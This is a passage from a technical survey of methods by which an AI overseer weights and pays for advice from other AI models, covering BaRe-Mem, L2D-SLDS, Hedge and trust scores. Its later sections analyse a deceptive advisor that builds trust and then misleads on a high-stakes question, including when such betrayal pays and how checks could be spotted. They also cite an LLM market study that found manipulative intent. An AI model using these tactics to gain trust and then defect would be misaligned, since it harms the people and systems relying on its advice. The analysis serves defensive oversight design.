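| Reads all advice, no reliability estimates | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Uses reliability estimates, always consults | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| How often BaRe-Mem consults | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

Relative weighting (third row) helped at every level of misleading advice, but it did slightly worse than ignoring the advisors when three-quarters of the advice was misleading, and 12 points worse when all of it was. Adding the option to answer alone removed this loss. All six overseer models showed the same pattern at the highest level, where BaRe-Mem beat the version that always consults by 13 to 35 points and beat working alone by 1.5 to 2.8 points. The small gain over working alone may be because a few advisor answers were still correct in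 that condition.

The option to abstain made little difference on the other three benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Qwen3-14B still sought advice on 85% of questions when all the advice was misleading, and scored 74.5% with or without the option, compared with 72.9% alone.

The method needs few verified outcomes. Recording outcomes for less than 1% of the questions, or about 170, already gave clear gains.

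### BaRe-Mem never discounts old evidence

Feng and colleagues name adapting to changes in advisors' reliability as a goal, but their method has no way to discount old outcomes. They prove that its estimates don't depend on the order of the outcomes, so it adjusts to a change as slowly as lifetime accuracy or plain Hedge.

Suppose the overseer is right 70% of the time alone, has only advisor A to consult, and follows A whenever A's lifetime accuracy is above 70%. If A's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% at round 100, its lifetime accuracy takes another 200 rounds to fall to 70%. The overseer makes 20 extra mistakes by following A during those rounds. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, A's estimated accuracy would fall below 70% in 22 rounds, and the overseer would make about two extra mistakes.

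None of the experiments changes an advisor partway through a run. The researchers shuffled the questions within each group of benchmarks and kept the misleading share constant. Another test, on how fast the method adapts, divided 6,404 tasks into eight blocks and measured how soon the method found the best workers. Because the workers stayed the same, this test measured initial learning. An overseer could add a forgetting factor, as ParetoBandit does, but nobody has yet tested this with BaRe-Mem's consultation rule.

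### Counting the price of advice

BaRe-Mem reads all the advisors' answers before it decides whether to use them, so it saves no money by answering without them. To save money, an overseer that pays for each answer has to decide whether to request it before seeing it.

If the overseer is a language model, ordinary code should decide when to rely on no advisor. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that could answer alone or ask an expert. At the highest penalty for asking, a model scored less with a correct expert answer than with a wrong answer of its own, yet the models asked in 21% to 94% of trials. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from −4 to +6.

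In a separate test on 2,000 trivia questions, You et al. let a simple rule outside the model choose whichever answer had the higher expected score. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions (a correct answer was worth 1 point). A rule that used each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one that used its stated confidence on each question. An overseer can therefore use a single figure for its own accuracy until it has a better signal than stated confidence.

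The value of advice can also change during a long task. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller, ARIA, to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one. ARIA distinguishes 24 situations by the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the model has already consulted. For each situation, it learns the average score from consulting and from not consulting, counting 1 for a solved task and subtracting a fixed penalty for each consultation. On 50 programming tasks, the cheap model alone solved 18% for $11.48, and the stronger model alone solved 62% for $45.90. With ARIA, the cheap model solved 48% for $22.09. ARIA stopped learning before the test, so it would not have adapted if either model had changed.

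### L2D-SLDS: paying for a forecast under drift

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a price for advice with a model of drift. The method, L2D-SLDS, is for numerical forecasts. In each round, the overseer makes its own forecast for free and may instead buy one from an advisor, which it uses unchanged. It then sees the outcome, but never learns what the other advisors would have forecast.

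The method uses three kinds of hidden quantity. A *shared state* moves the outcome and all the forecasts together, a *private state* for each advisor moves only that advisor's forecasts, and a *regime* determines how these states change and how noisy they are. In the simple form used in the experiments, with the last known outcome as a reference point, the equations are

shared state: gₜ = a gₜ₋₁ + noise,

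private state of advisor k: uₜₖ = b uₜ₋₁,ₖ + noise,

advisor k's forecast minus the reference: dₜₖ = cₖ gₜ + uₜₖ + noise,

reference minus the outcome: rₜ = c₀ gₜ + noise.

The numbers a and b and the size of the noise depend on the regime, which can switch between rounds. Adding the last two lines gives the advisor's error. (The method also rescales all values to keep them within fixed limits.)

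Because the advisors share a state, one purchased forecast also provides information about the others. Within a regime, if the overseer consults A, its expectation of B's forecast changes by

(σ_AB / σ_AA) × (A's forecast − what the overseer expected from A),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two forecasts and σ_AA is the variance of A's. The variance of B's forecast falls by σ_AB²/σ_AA. Suppose both variances are 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If A's forecast is 2 units higher than expected, the overseer raises its expectation for B by 1.6, and B's variance drops from 4 to 1.44. With separate filters, the overseer's uncertainty about B would only have grown.

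Before buying, the overseer calculates the expected squared error of each advisor's forecast H of the outcome Y:

(mean of H − mean of Y)² + Var(H) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(H, Y).

The overseer adds each advisor's fee to its expected squared error and chooses the option with the lowest total. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 4, which is also the expected squared error of the overseer's own best forecast. If an advisor's forecast has the same mean as the outcome, a variance of 3 and a covariance of 3 with the outcome, its expected squared error is 1, so it is worth a fee of up to 3. If the covariance were only 1.5, the expected squared error would be 4 and the forecast would be worth nothing.

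### Tests of L2D-SLDS

Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on temperature records from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, with four simple statistical forecasters as advisors. They compared it with eight bandit rules, including one that discounts old results and two that reset after detecting a change. The table shows the average squared error plus fees.

| | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
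| Fee per consultation | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| L2D-SLDS | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
| Best of the eight bandit rules | 0.966 | 2.768 | 2.360 |
| Bandit rule that discounts old results | 1.127 | 2.899 | 2.382 |

The advantage over the best rival was about 10% in Jena but less than 2% in the other two cities. In Delhi, L2D-SLDS requested advice in only 8 of 472 rounds, and its own forecasts had an average squared error of 0.968, so advice could do little to improve them.

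The researchers then varied the fee in Jena.

| Fee | Rounds with a consultation | Cost of L2D-SLDS | Cost of the best bandit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.502 | 2.768 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 2.669 | 2.874 |
| 0.8 | 61% | 3.078 | 3.290 |
| 1.6 | 40% | 3.319 | 3.521 |
| 3.2 | 14% | 3.752 | 3.950 |
| 6.4 | 0% | 4.183 | 4.183 |

At the highest fee in the table, always consulting an advisor would have cost 8.898. L2D-SLDS had no preset budget, but it stopped consulting advisors because the expected improvement no longer covered the fee.

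The evidence on changing reliability is more limited. The forecasters' formulas never changed, so their reliability could change only with the weather. In a simulation where the better advisor changed with the regime, allowing for switches cut the loss from 0.178 to 0.101, but the researchers gave the method the true equations. When there were no switches, allowing for them raised the loss only from 0.114 to 0.116.

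They also withdrew three advisors in turn and later brought them back. In Jena, over the first 20 rounds after each return, the cost was 1.726 when beliefs about the absent advisor had been updated throughout and 1.987 when those beliefs were reset. This favours keeping a suspended advisor's record if the advisor hasn't changed. If its provider has replaced the model in the meantime, the old record could mislead.

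### What the regret result assumes

Montreuil and colleagues prove that regret can grow no faster than about √T over T rounds. They measure it against an overseer with the same information that always makes the choice with the lowest expected cost. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within known limits and arrive before the next decision. It also requires one of two further conditions:

- One of the fitted models is exactly right, and any error about which option is cheaper shows up in the outcomes or in the cost of the chosen option.
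- Some fitted models are nearly right, with errors that are smaller the longer the run, and past data with every advisor's forecast are sufficient to rule out the bad models.

The bound doesn't grow with the number of changes because these conditions already require a model that predicts the changes well. Fixed share works without such a model but requires full feedback.

L2D-SLDS also makes no deliberate checks on advisors it doesn't favour, relying on the outcomes and the shared state to detect when they improve. Garivier and Moulines' warning about unchecked advisors still applies to improvements that don't show up in either. In Delhi, with eight purchases in 472 rounds, the overseer would probably have missed such an improvement.

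### Choosing between the two methods

| | BaRe-Mem | L2D-SLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of advice | Answers that are right or wrong | Numerical forecasts |
| Feedback needed | Verified outcomes for the advisors' answers and the overseer's own; about 170 questions already help | Past data with every advisor's forecast (469 to 1,800 rounds in the tests), then the outcome and the purchased forecast |
| Drift | None; all evidence counts equally | Gradual changes and switches like those in the past data |
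| Cost of advice | Already paid when the overseer decides | Weighed against the expected improvement before buying |
| Other requirements | Access to the overseer model's internal representations | Stable relations between the advisors' forecasts |

Neither method has been shown to handle a provider's update to an AI model. BaRe-Mem would react too slowly if the advisor already had a long record. L2D-SLDS keeps its equations fixed once it is in use, so its inferences about unconsulted advisors could be wrong if an update changes how one advisor's forecasts relate to the others'.

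For most overseers, a simpler version of BaRe-Mem's comparison is safer. The overseer records its own answer before consulting and tracks the accuracy of its solo answers and its answers after consulting, giving older results less weight. It consults when consulting improves its estimated accuracy by more than the fee. It can discount its solo results more slowly, because it usually knows when its own model has changed. If its accuracy is 65% alone and 75% after consulting, a forgetting factor of 0.95 for both estimates would make working alone look better about 17% of the time, assuming independent errors. Raising the factor for solo answers to 0.99 reduces that to about 10%.

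The overseer also has to keep both records current. While it works alone, it should still consult on a random sample of questions, as with any advisor it doesn't favour. While it consults, it should still answer some questions by itself first, so that it has a recent measure of how well it does without help.

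## Limiting the harm from an advisor that earns trust and then misuses it

Comparing advice with the overseer's own answers gives little protection against a deceptive advisor, because the advisor can match those answers until the overseer relies on it for something important. The overseer usually can't tell in advance whether it has such an advisor, so it needs to know how much harm one could do under each method of weighting the advisors.

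*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) provides some evidence of this risk from a simulated market where language models acted as sellers and buyers had only reputations to go by. Nobody told the models to cheat, but probes of their intentions found signs of manipulation aimed at the early rounds, before buyers' monitoring had matured (43% of the time), at differences in the value of deals (23%), and at the delay before misconduct affects a reputation (16%). These rates measure intent, so they don't show how much harm the sellers did.

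### Hedge with a constant learning rate

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies an overseer that uses Hedge with two advisors. The honest advisor is right with probability m. The deceptive one knows the correct answers and the overseer's rule, and tries to maximize the overseer's total loss. Following only the honest advisor gives an error rate of 1 − m, which is 0.20 if m is 0.8.

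Suppose first that the deceptive advisor must fix all its answers in advance. Etesami and colleagues prove that it can then do hardly more harm than by being wrong every time. Hedge soon removes almost all the weight from an advisor that is always wrong, and over a long run the overseer's error rate approaches 0.20.

The result is worse if the deceptive advisor can watch the weights change and adapt its advice. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that such an advisor can keep the long-run error rate above 1 − m, but cannot push it above 1 − m². For m = 0.8, these bounds are 0.20 and 0.36.

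The upper limit exists because the deceptive advisor gains weight only when it is right and the honest advisor is wrong, which can happen in at most a fraction 1 − m of rounds. At the limit, the overseer is always wrong in a fraction 1 − m of rounds and errs at the honest rate in the rest:

(1 − m) × 1 + m × (1 − m) = 1 − m².

This limit applies at every constant learning rate. When the learning rate η is small, the Hoeffding bound behind Hedge's guarantee gives a tighter limit, keeping the long-run error rate within η/8 of the honest advisor's. The table combines the two limits for m = 0.8. Its last column shows an error rate that the deceptive advisor can certainly cause, calculated from a formula by Bayraktar and colleagues.

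| Learning rate η | Long-run error rate is at most | The deceptive advisor can reach at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| 0.693 (each mistake halves the weight) | 0.287 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.272 |

An overseer with a low constant rate therefore loses little to this advisor. Etesami and colleagues also give an efficient way to compute the worst possible loss for particular settings, so an overseer can check its settings before using them.

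### A learning rate that shrinks

The overseer can remove the excess entirely by lowering the learning rate over time. With two advisors, Bayraktar and colleagues use a rate of √(8 ln 2/t) in round t. The overseer should recompute every weight in each round from the advisor's total loss, using the current rate:

weight of advisor i ∝ exp(−ηₜ × total loss of i).

Its expected loss over T rounds then exceeds the honest advisor's by at most

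2√(T ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8),

which is about 38 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 118 in 10,000. The excess per round shrinks towards zero, so the long-run error rate is 1 − m again.

Multiplying the previous weight by exp(−ηₜ × latest loss), as Hedge does with a constant rate, gives different weights when the rate shrinks. Each loss permanently keeps the rate that applied when it occurred, so early losses count more than later ones. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) cites a theorem by Orabona and Pál that incremental updates of this general kind can have regret proportional to time. *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021) reports a similar failure for a version based on entropy, the family to which Hedge belongs, and fixes it by pulling the decision slightly back towards its starting point after each update.

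Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, show how much the difference matters when someone falsifies the scores. This could happen if an advisor learned to fool the judge model that grades it. In their setting, the advisors' true reliability stays constant, but an adversary may change the losses that the overseer sees by a total of up to C. A right-or-wrong score that the adversary reverses adds 1 to C. With recomputed weights, regret is at most of the order of

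ln K / Δ + C,

where K is the number of advisors and Δ is the gap in expected loss between the best advisor and the next. This holds for a run of any length, and the overseer needs to know neither Δ nor C. No rule can avoid a cost proportional to C, since false scores can hide which advisor is better for that many rounds.

Incremental weights are much worse, with regret of at least the order of C/Δ in one of their examples. Suppose one advisor is better by 15 percentage points, but in the first 50 rounds the overseer sees that advisor get every answer wrong and the other get every answer right. If later scores match their expected values, recomputed weights favour the better advisor from about round 380, after roughly 50 extra mistakes. Incremental weights with a rate proportional to 1/√t take until about round 2,460, after roughly 360 extra mistakes.

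### Resisting deception slows the response to drift

Recomputed weights depend on lifetime totals, so if A declines after 1,000 good rounds, the weights take another 1,000 rounds to become equal, as in plain Hedge. They also change slowly after that because the learning rate has shrunk. B's weight takes about 300 more rounds to reach 0.9, compared with about 30 at a constant learning rate of 0.5.

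Fixed share follows drift much better, but its tracking regret per round shrinks to zero only if switches become rarer. The table gives the fixed-share bound for two advisors over a very long run, with settings tuned to the expected frequency of changes. The last column covers the case where nothing drifts and the other advisor is deceptive.

| Expected rounds between changes | Learning rate | Most the error rate can exceed that of perfectly timed switching | Most it can exceed that of one steady honest advisor |
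|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 17.7 points | 10.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

An overseer that prepares for a change every 100 rounds could therefore lose up to 10 points to a deceptive advisor, even if no innocent change ever happens. No setting gives a strong guarantee against both innocent changes and deception. As with filters, the overseer can adapt quickly just after an announced update and slowly otherwise.

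### When advice depends on the weights

Regret compares the overseer's loss with the loss from another choice, assuming the advisors' answers would have stayed the same. But a deceptive advisor might have answered differently if the overseer had trusted it more.

Suppose advisor D is right 90% of the time while its weight is below one half and 50% of the time when its weight is higher. Advisor B is right 75% of the time regardless of the weights. An overseer that keeps D's weight at 0.4 and B's at 0.6 for 1,000 rounds can expect 190 mistakes. D itself can be expected to make 100, so the overseer's regret against D is 90. That regret makes the overseer seem to have trusted D too little, even though D would have made 500 mistakes if the overseer had followed it throughout.

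*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes *policy regret* instead, which is the overseer's loss minus the loss it would have had under the best alternative, including any change in the advisors' behaviour that the alternative would have caused. In the example, the best single advisor to follow throughout is B, which would have led to 250 mistakes, so the overseer's policy regret is −60. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural meaning against an adversary that adapts.

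The bounds in the previous tables are still meaningful because they compare the overseer with an honest advisor whose answers don't depend on the weights. They don't measure how much the overseer could have gained by giving D a different weight.

Arora and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In their proof, the overseer's first choice determines the losses in all later rounds. Ordinary regret is zero because every choice after the first mistake is equally bad. An overseer could face something similar if it gave an advisor lasting access to its systems in the first round.

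A guarantee is possible if the adversary reacts only to the overseer's last few choices. The overseer keeps the same choice for a block of rounds, then updates once using the block's average loss. Reactions to choices from earlier blocks then affect only the start of each block. But the guarantee is weak over a realistic number of rounds. With two advisors, partial feedback and 10,000 rounds, the ordinary regret bound for a standard rule is about 310. The policy-regret bound is about 1,900 if the adversary remembers one choice and 4,100 if it remembers ten.

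Hiding from advisors their weights, their scores and one another's answers is probably a better defence. It brings them closer to the position of the deceptive advisor that fixed its answers in advance, which did almost no lasting harm under Hedge even though it knew every correct answer. A provider may still be able to infer its system's weight from how often the overseer consults it.

### One question with a stake of 100

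The guarantees for Hedge and fixed share assume losses between 0 and 1. If the largest possible loss is 100, the usual bound is 100 times as large, so one bad answer to an important question can outweigh a long record of good advice.

Suppose an honest advisor and a deceptive one both answer 200 routine questions, each with a stake of 1, and one important question with a stake of 100. The honest advisor has a 90% chance of being right on any question. The deceptive advisor is right on 99% of the routine questions and wrong on the important one.

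| | Honest advisor | Deceptive advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on 200 routine questions | 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss on the important question | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 102 |
| Share of answers that are right | 90% | 98.5% |

If the overseer counts mistakes and uses Hedge with a rate of 0.1, the deceptive advisor has a weight of 0.86 when the important question arrives, and the overseer's expected loss on that question is 87. If the honest advisor turns out to be right, the deceptive advisor's weight then falls only to 0.85, because the most damaging answer in the record counts as only one mistake.

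*Stake-weighted scoring* multiplies each loss by the question's stake. The usual bound then allows the overseer's loss to exceed the better advisor's by 835, although the stakes total only 300. If the overseer knows the stakes in advance, it can lower the learning rate to 0.023, which reduces the bound to about 60. Nearly all of that comes from the important question. At this rate, the deceptive advisor's weight is only 0.60 after 200 routine answers, so the expected loss on the important question is 64. After that question, the advisor's weight drops to 0.13.

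Stake-weighted scoring does more to prevent a second betrayal than the first. The overseer can also keep a separate set of weights for important questions, starting from equal weights, so that an advisor can't earn influence over them by answering routine ones well. But important questions may be so rare that these weights stay almost equal for years.

### Filters misread chosen mistakes

A filter treats an advisor's mistakes as random, but a deceptive advisor can choose which questions to get wrong.

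Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a stake of 100 and the others a stake of 1. An advisor that is wrong on exactly those 50 is 95% accurate, so a filter that counts right answers ranks it above an honest advisor that is 90% accurate at both stakes. But following the first advisor loses 5,000 in total, compared with an expected 595 for the honest one. Making the filter adapt faster doesn't help, because its estimate of overall accuracy is already correct, and the mistake is to apply that estimate to the high-stakes questions.

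The overseer could add to a hidden Markov model a deceptive type that is as accurate as an honest advisor on routine questions and always wrong on important ones. Routine answers then provide no evidence about the advisor's type, so an overseer that starts with a 1% probability of deception still has a 1% probability after 10,000 routine questions. The overseer can use this probability to decide when to ask a person. If an honest advisor is right 90% of the time and asking a person costs 30 on an important question with a stake of 100, the overseer should follow the advisor only while the probability of deception is below 22%. But the starting probability is a guess, and routine results can't correct it.

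Forgetting old results also erases the record of bad behaviour. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, ten mistakes in a row lower an advisor's estimated accuracy from 90% to 54%, but twelve right answers then bring it back to 75%. Without forgetting, the same ten mistakes after 100 rounds at 90% lower the estimate only to 82%. The alarms described earlier are also somewhat slow to respond, since even the fastest test needs several mistakes to trigger it.

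### Equal weights limit influence but never reduce it

With N advisors and equal weights, a deceptive advisor has an influence of 1/N, and a good record can't increase it. A bad record can't reduce it either. If the others are honest with accuracy m, and the overseer picks one advisor at random each round, its error rate can be as high as

1 − m + m/N.

For five advisors and m = 0.8, that is 0.36, or 160 extra mistakes from equal weights in every 1,000 rounds. With a shrinking learning rate, Hedge is guaranteed to make at most 57 extra mistakes in the first 1,000 rounds. Up to about round 130, however, Hedge's guaranteed limit is higher than the number of extra mistakes equal weights can cause.

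A majority vote does better when the honest advisors err independently. Five such advisors, each 80% accurate, produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If one of them is replaced by an advisor that is always wrong, the majority is still correct 82% of the time. Removing the deceptive advisor and settling ties by a coin toss would raise this to 90%, so an overseer who weights advisors equally should still be ready to exclude an advisor.

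The table compares the methods when one advisor is deceptive. The last row assumes five advisors, four of them honest and right 90% of the time.

| | Hedge or fixed share | Filter | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against deception | Total loss stays near the honest advisor's if the learning rate is low and stakes are similar | None, unless the filter's model describes the deception correctly | Influence never exceeds 1/N |
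| Effect of a long good record | Weight can approach 1 | Weight can approach 1 | None |
| Effect of repeated bad advice | Weight falls | Weight falls, then recovers as the evidence fades | None |
| Expected loss if the advisor misuses one question with a stake of 100 | Up to nearly 100 | Up to nearly 100 | 28 |

Hedge and fixed share are best against an advisor that misbehaves often on questions of similar importance. Equal weights are safer against one that may misbehave once, on a question that matters far more than the rest.

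### When misusing trust pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how reputations form when people's motives are uncertain. In these models, people can show that they are reliable only through what they do. Reliable behaviour builds credibility, which can support a long-term relationship without a binding contract, but people sometimes benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built.

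A simple calculation shows when cashing in pays. Suppose an advisor gains 1 from each round in which the overseer trusts it, and the relationship continues after each round with probability 0.99. Its expected future gain from staying trusted is

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99.

If misusing trust on one question would gain an advisor 100 but end the relationship, misuse benefits the advisor slightly more than honesty. On a question worth 50, honesty benefits it more. An overseer can therefore make honesty more attractive by splitting large decisions into smaller ones. The overseer should also be more careful when a relationship is about to end, such as just before replacing an advisor.

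This reasoning only works if the advisor values future trust. A company that sells AI advice usually does, but an AI system with its own aims might not, in which case the prospect of losing future influence wouldn't deter it.

Limited records weaken reputations further. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a market in which newcomers see only the last few periods of a long-lived player's behaviour. Trust in an opportunistic player grows gradually, even though the players who deal with it know it is opportunistic. They benefit from the growing "reputation bubble" and add to it, at the expense of less informed successors. A forgetting factor limits the record in a similar way. An organisation could create the same problem by giving each new team only a summary of an advisor's recent performance. It can avoid this by keeping a permanent record of serious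 failures, even if its reliability estimates discount old results.

### Capping weights

A *weight cap* sets a maximum weight for any advisor and gives any weight above it to the others. In the table, the overseer has two advisors and picks one at random according to their weights. The advisor it trusts more is right 90% of the time if honest, and the other is right 75% of the time.

| Highest weight allowed | Expected loss if the favourite misuses a question with a stake of 100 | Extra mistakes per 100 routine questions if the favourite is honest |
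|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cap) | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

Because the cap increases losses on routine questions, the overseer has reason to apply it only to important ones. If the overseer knew the probability of misuse, it wouldn't need a cap to minimise its expected loss. In this example, it should rely entirely on its favourite when that probability is below one in six and entirely on the other advisor when it is higher. A cap is useful when the overseer can't estimate the probability or can't tolerate the largest loss. It works best for decisions that can be divided, such as how much money to invest. For a yes-or-no decision, it reduces the chance of the full loss but not its size.

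### Losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a trust score for file-sharing networks whose members might behave well until they had a good reputation. For each period, it combines recent behaviour R with the historical average H:

trust = αR + βH + γ(R − H).

γ is larger when recent behaviour has declined from its historical level than when it has improved. In one test, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. If behaviour falls from a historical 0.9 to 0.5, the last term lowers trust from 0.82 to 0.74. If behaviour rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the term raises trust only from 0.58 to 0.60.

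The historical average can also give bad periods more weight by weighting each period by 1/R, where R is the member's score in that period. If a member scored 1 in five periods and 0.25 in five others, its plain average is 0.63 and its weighted average is 0.40.

In simulations with about 1,000 members, Srivatsa and colleagues measured the penalty for misbehaving as the average amount by which a member's behaviour was better than its trust score. A high penalty means that a member has to behave well for a long time to gain a little trust. With a simple trust score, the penalty was close to zero. Under TrustGuard, extending the memory from 5 periods to 15 made the penalty almost five times as high. To avoid storing every result, they also summarised older periods more coarsely, so that eight numbers covered 256 periods. Bad behaviour still disappeared from the record after 256 periods.

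A fixed ratio between the rates for losing and gaining trust may not be enough, because recovery is slow only if the rate for gaining trust is low. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of simulated environments for training AI agents, uses rates of 0.30 for losing trust and 0.10 for gaining it, based on findings about human relationships. A simple score with these rates would lose 30% of its value after each mistake and move 10% of the way to 1 after each right answer. For an advisor with 90% accuracy, the score would average 0.75. Ten mistakes in a row would lower it from 0.75 to 0.02, but thirteen right answers in a row would restore it.

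Such a score also no longer estimates accuracy, since an advisor that is right 75% of the time averages 0.50. The overseer should therefore also keep an ordinary estimate of accuracy to decide whether an advisor is better than a person or another fallback. Slow recovery also penalises an honest advisor whose provider has fixed a fault. A readmission test can limit that penalty, but it should include questions like the ones on which the advisor failed.

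### Unannounced checks

The overseer can mix questions with known answers into the important ones. If a share a of the apparently important questions are checks, and the advisor can't tell which, then it misuses an average of

(1 − a) / a

real questions before it fails a check. That is four if 20% are checks and one if half are. Since an honest advisor with 90% accuracy also fails one check in ten, a single failure shouldn't be decisive. If a deceptive advisor is always wrong on important questions, each failure multiplies the odds of deception by ten. Two failures in a row raise a 1% suspicion to about 50%, and three raise it to 91%.

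Checks are most valuable when real outcomes arrive late or never, because prompt outcomes would expose the advisor at its first real failure anyway. Srivatsa and colleagues found that hiding misconduct for a time equal to 5% of the system's memory reduced the cost of misbehaving by 10%, and hiding it for 30% reduced the cost by 34%.

Checks work only if the advisor can't tell them from real questions. An advisor that recognises them will pass them all, and the overseer will then trust it more than if there had been no checks. The safest checks are therefore real questions that the overseer has already answered by other means.

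### Negative weights for advisors that are usually wrong

On a yes-or-no question, an advisor that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because the overseer can reverse its answer. If advisors err independently, the best vote weight for one with accuracy p is

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 2.2 for an accuracy of 90%, 0 for 50% and −2.2 for 10%.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) used negative weights to train simulated robots from experts' judgments about which of two behaviours was better. The method learns the quality of the behaviours and the trust in each expert together, without verified outcomes. In simulations with three reliable experts and one that consistently preferred the worse behaviour, it found the right ranking in all 200 runs and gave that expert a weight of about −0.84. With one reliable expert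 and three adversarial ones, it got the ranking backwards every time. The judgments fit equally well if the ranking and all the trust values are reversed, so the method adopts the majority's ranking. An overseer with verified outcomes can use them to tell which ranking is right.

When the adversarial expert reversed only some of its judgments, the method gave it a weight near or slightly above zero. Negative weights therefore wouldn't neutralise an advisor that is usually honest and misleads the overseer only when it matters.

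Negative weights can give a deceptive advisor more power. Suppose the overseer gives a deceptive advisor, D, a vote weight of −2.2 and another advisor, B, which is right 75% of the time, a weight of 1.1. The reversed answer from D then decides every question. If D starts telling the truth, the overseer will be wrong every time, but with D's weight at zero it would still be right 75% of the time. Negative weights are best kept for errors with a known and stable cause, such as an advisor that confuses two labels. An advisor that may be choosing its mistakes should get a weight of zero.

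## Getting advisors to report what they believe

An advisor can distort its answers without any intent to cause harm. If a provider earns a fee for each question its model answers, it benefits when the overseer gives that model more weight, so it may train the model to make whatever forecasts gain the most weight. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the advisor optimizes for a low expected loss. If the advisor optimizes for influence, its best forecast also depends on how the overseer turns losses into weights.

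The distortion is worst when the overseer follows the advisor with the best score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't come first, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle admitted to skewing forecasts this way.

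### Why Hedge can reward exaggeration

Hedge creates a milder form of the same problem. Suppose five advisors each have a weight of 0.2, and the overseer uses the Brier score with a learning rate of 1. One advisor believes an event has probability 0.5, and the other four report 0.1.

| Advisor's report | New weight if the event happens | New weight if it doesn't | Expected new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
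| 0.50 (honest) | 0.304 | 0.164 | 0.2344 |
| 0.64 | 0.331 | 0.144 | 0.2370 |
| 0.80 | 0.351 | 0.118 | 0.2341 |

The honest report has the lowest expected loss, but a report of 0.64 earns the most expected weight because Hedge rescales the weights after each round. If the event happens, the four rivals lose a lot of weight before rescaling, so a good score gains the advisor a larger share. If it doesn't happen, the rivals score almost perfectly and a good score gains less. The advisor therefore shifts its report towards the outcome its rivals consider unlikely. This raises its expected weight by only about 1%, but it gives the overseer a forecast 14 percentage points away from what the advisor believes.

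The direction of the distortion depends on the weights and the rivals' reports, so the overseer can't correct it by adjusting every forecast the same way. A lower learning rate reduces the distortion. At a rate of 0.1, the advisor's best report in this example is 0.51.

### A weight update borrowed from betting

A weighting rule is *incentive-compatible*, or truthful, if an advisor gains the most influence by reporting what it believes. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) builds such a rule from a *wagering mechanism*, in which people bet on their own forecasts and divide the total stakes according to their scores. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues had designed a wagering mechanism in 2008 in which people do best by forecasting honestly.

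Freeman and colleagues treat weight as the money. Each advisor stakes a fraction η of its weight, at most one half, and gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average ℓ̄ of all the advisors' losses:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)).

In the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), each advisor stakes only a fraction of its weight, because an advisor that staked everything could lose nearly all its weight in one bad round and take a long time to recover. Any weight one advisor gains comes from the others, so the weights still sum to one and the overseer doesn't have to rescale them.

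To see why honesty is best, separate the advisor's own loss from the others':

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − η(1 − wᵢ)ℓᵢ + η × the sum of wⱼℓⱼ over the other advisors).

The advisor's report affects only ℓᵢ, and the factor multiplying ℓᵢ is the same whatever the outcome. An advisor that wants the highest expected weight in the next round must therefore minimise its expected loss, which it does by reporting its belief. With the Brier score, an advisor that believes q and reports p gives up an expected weight of

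η wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)(p − q)².

In the example above, with η at 0.5, an honest report gives an expected weight of 0.2128, while a report of 0.64 gives 0.2112. The advisor doesn't need to know what its rivals will say. The rule requires a score with a fixed maximum, so it can't use the logarithmic score.

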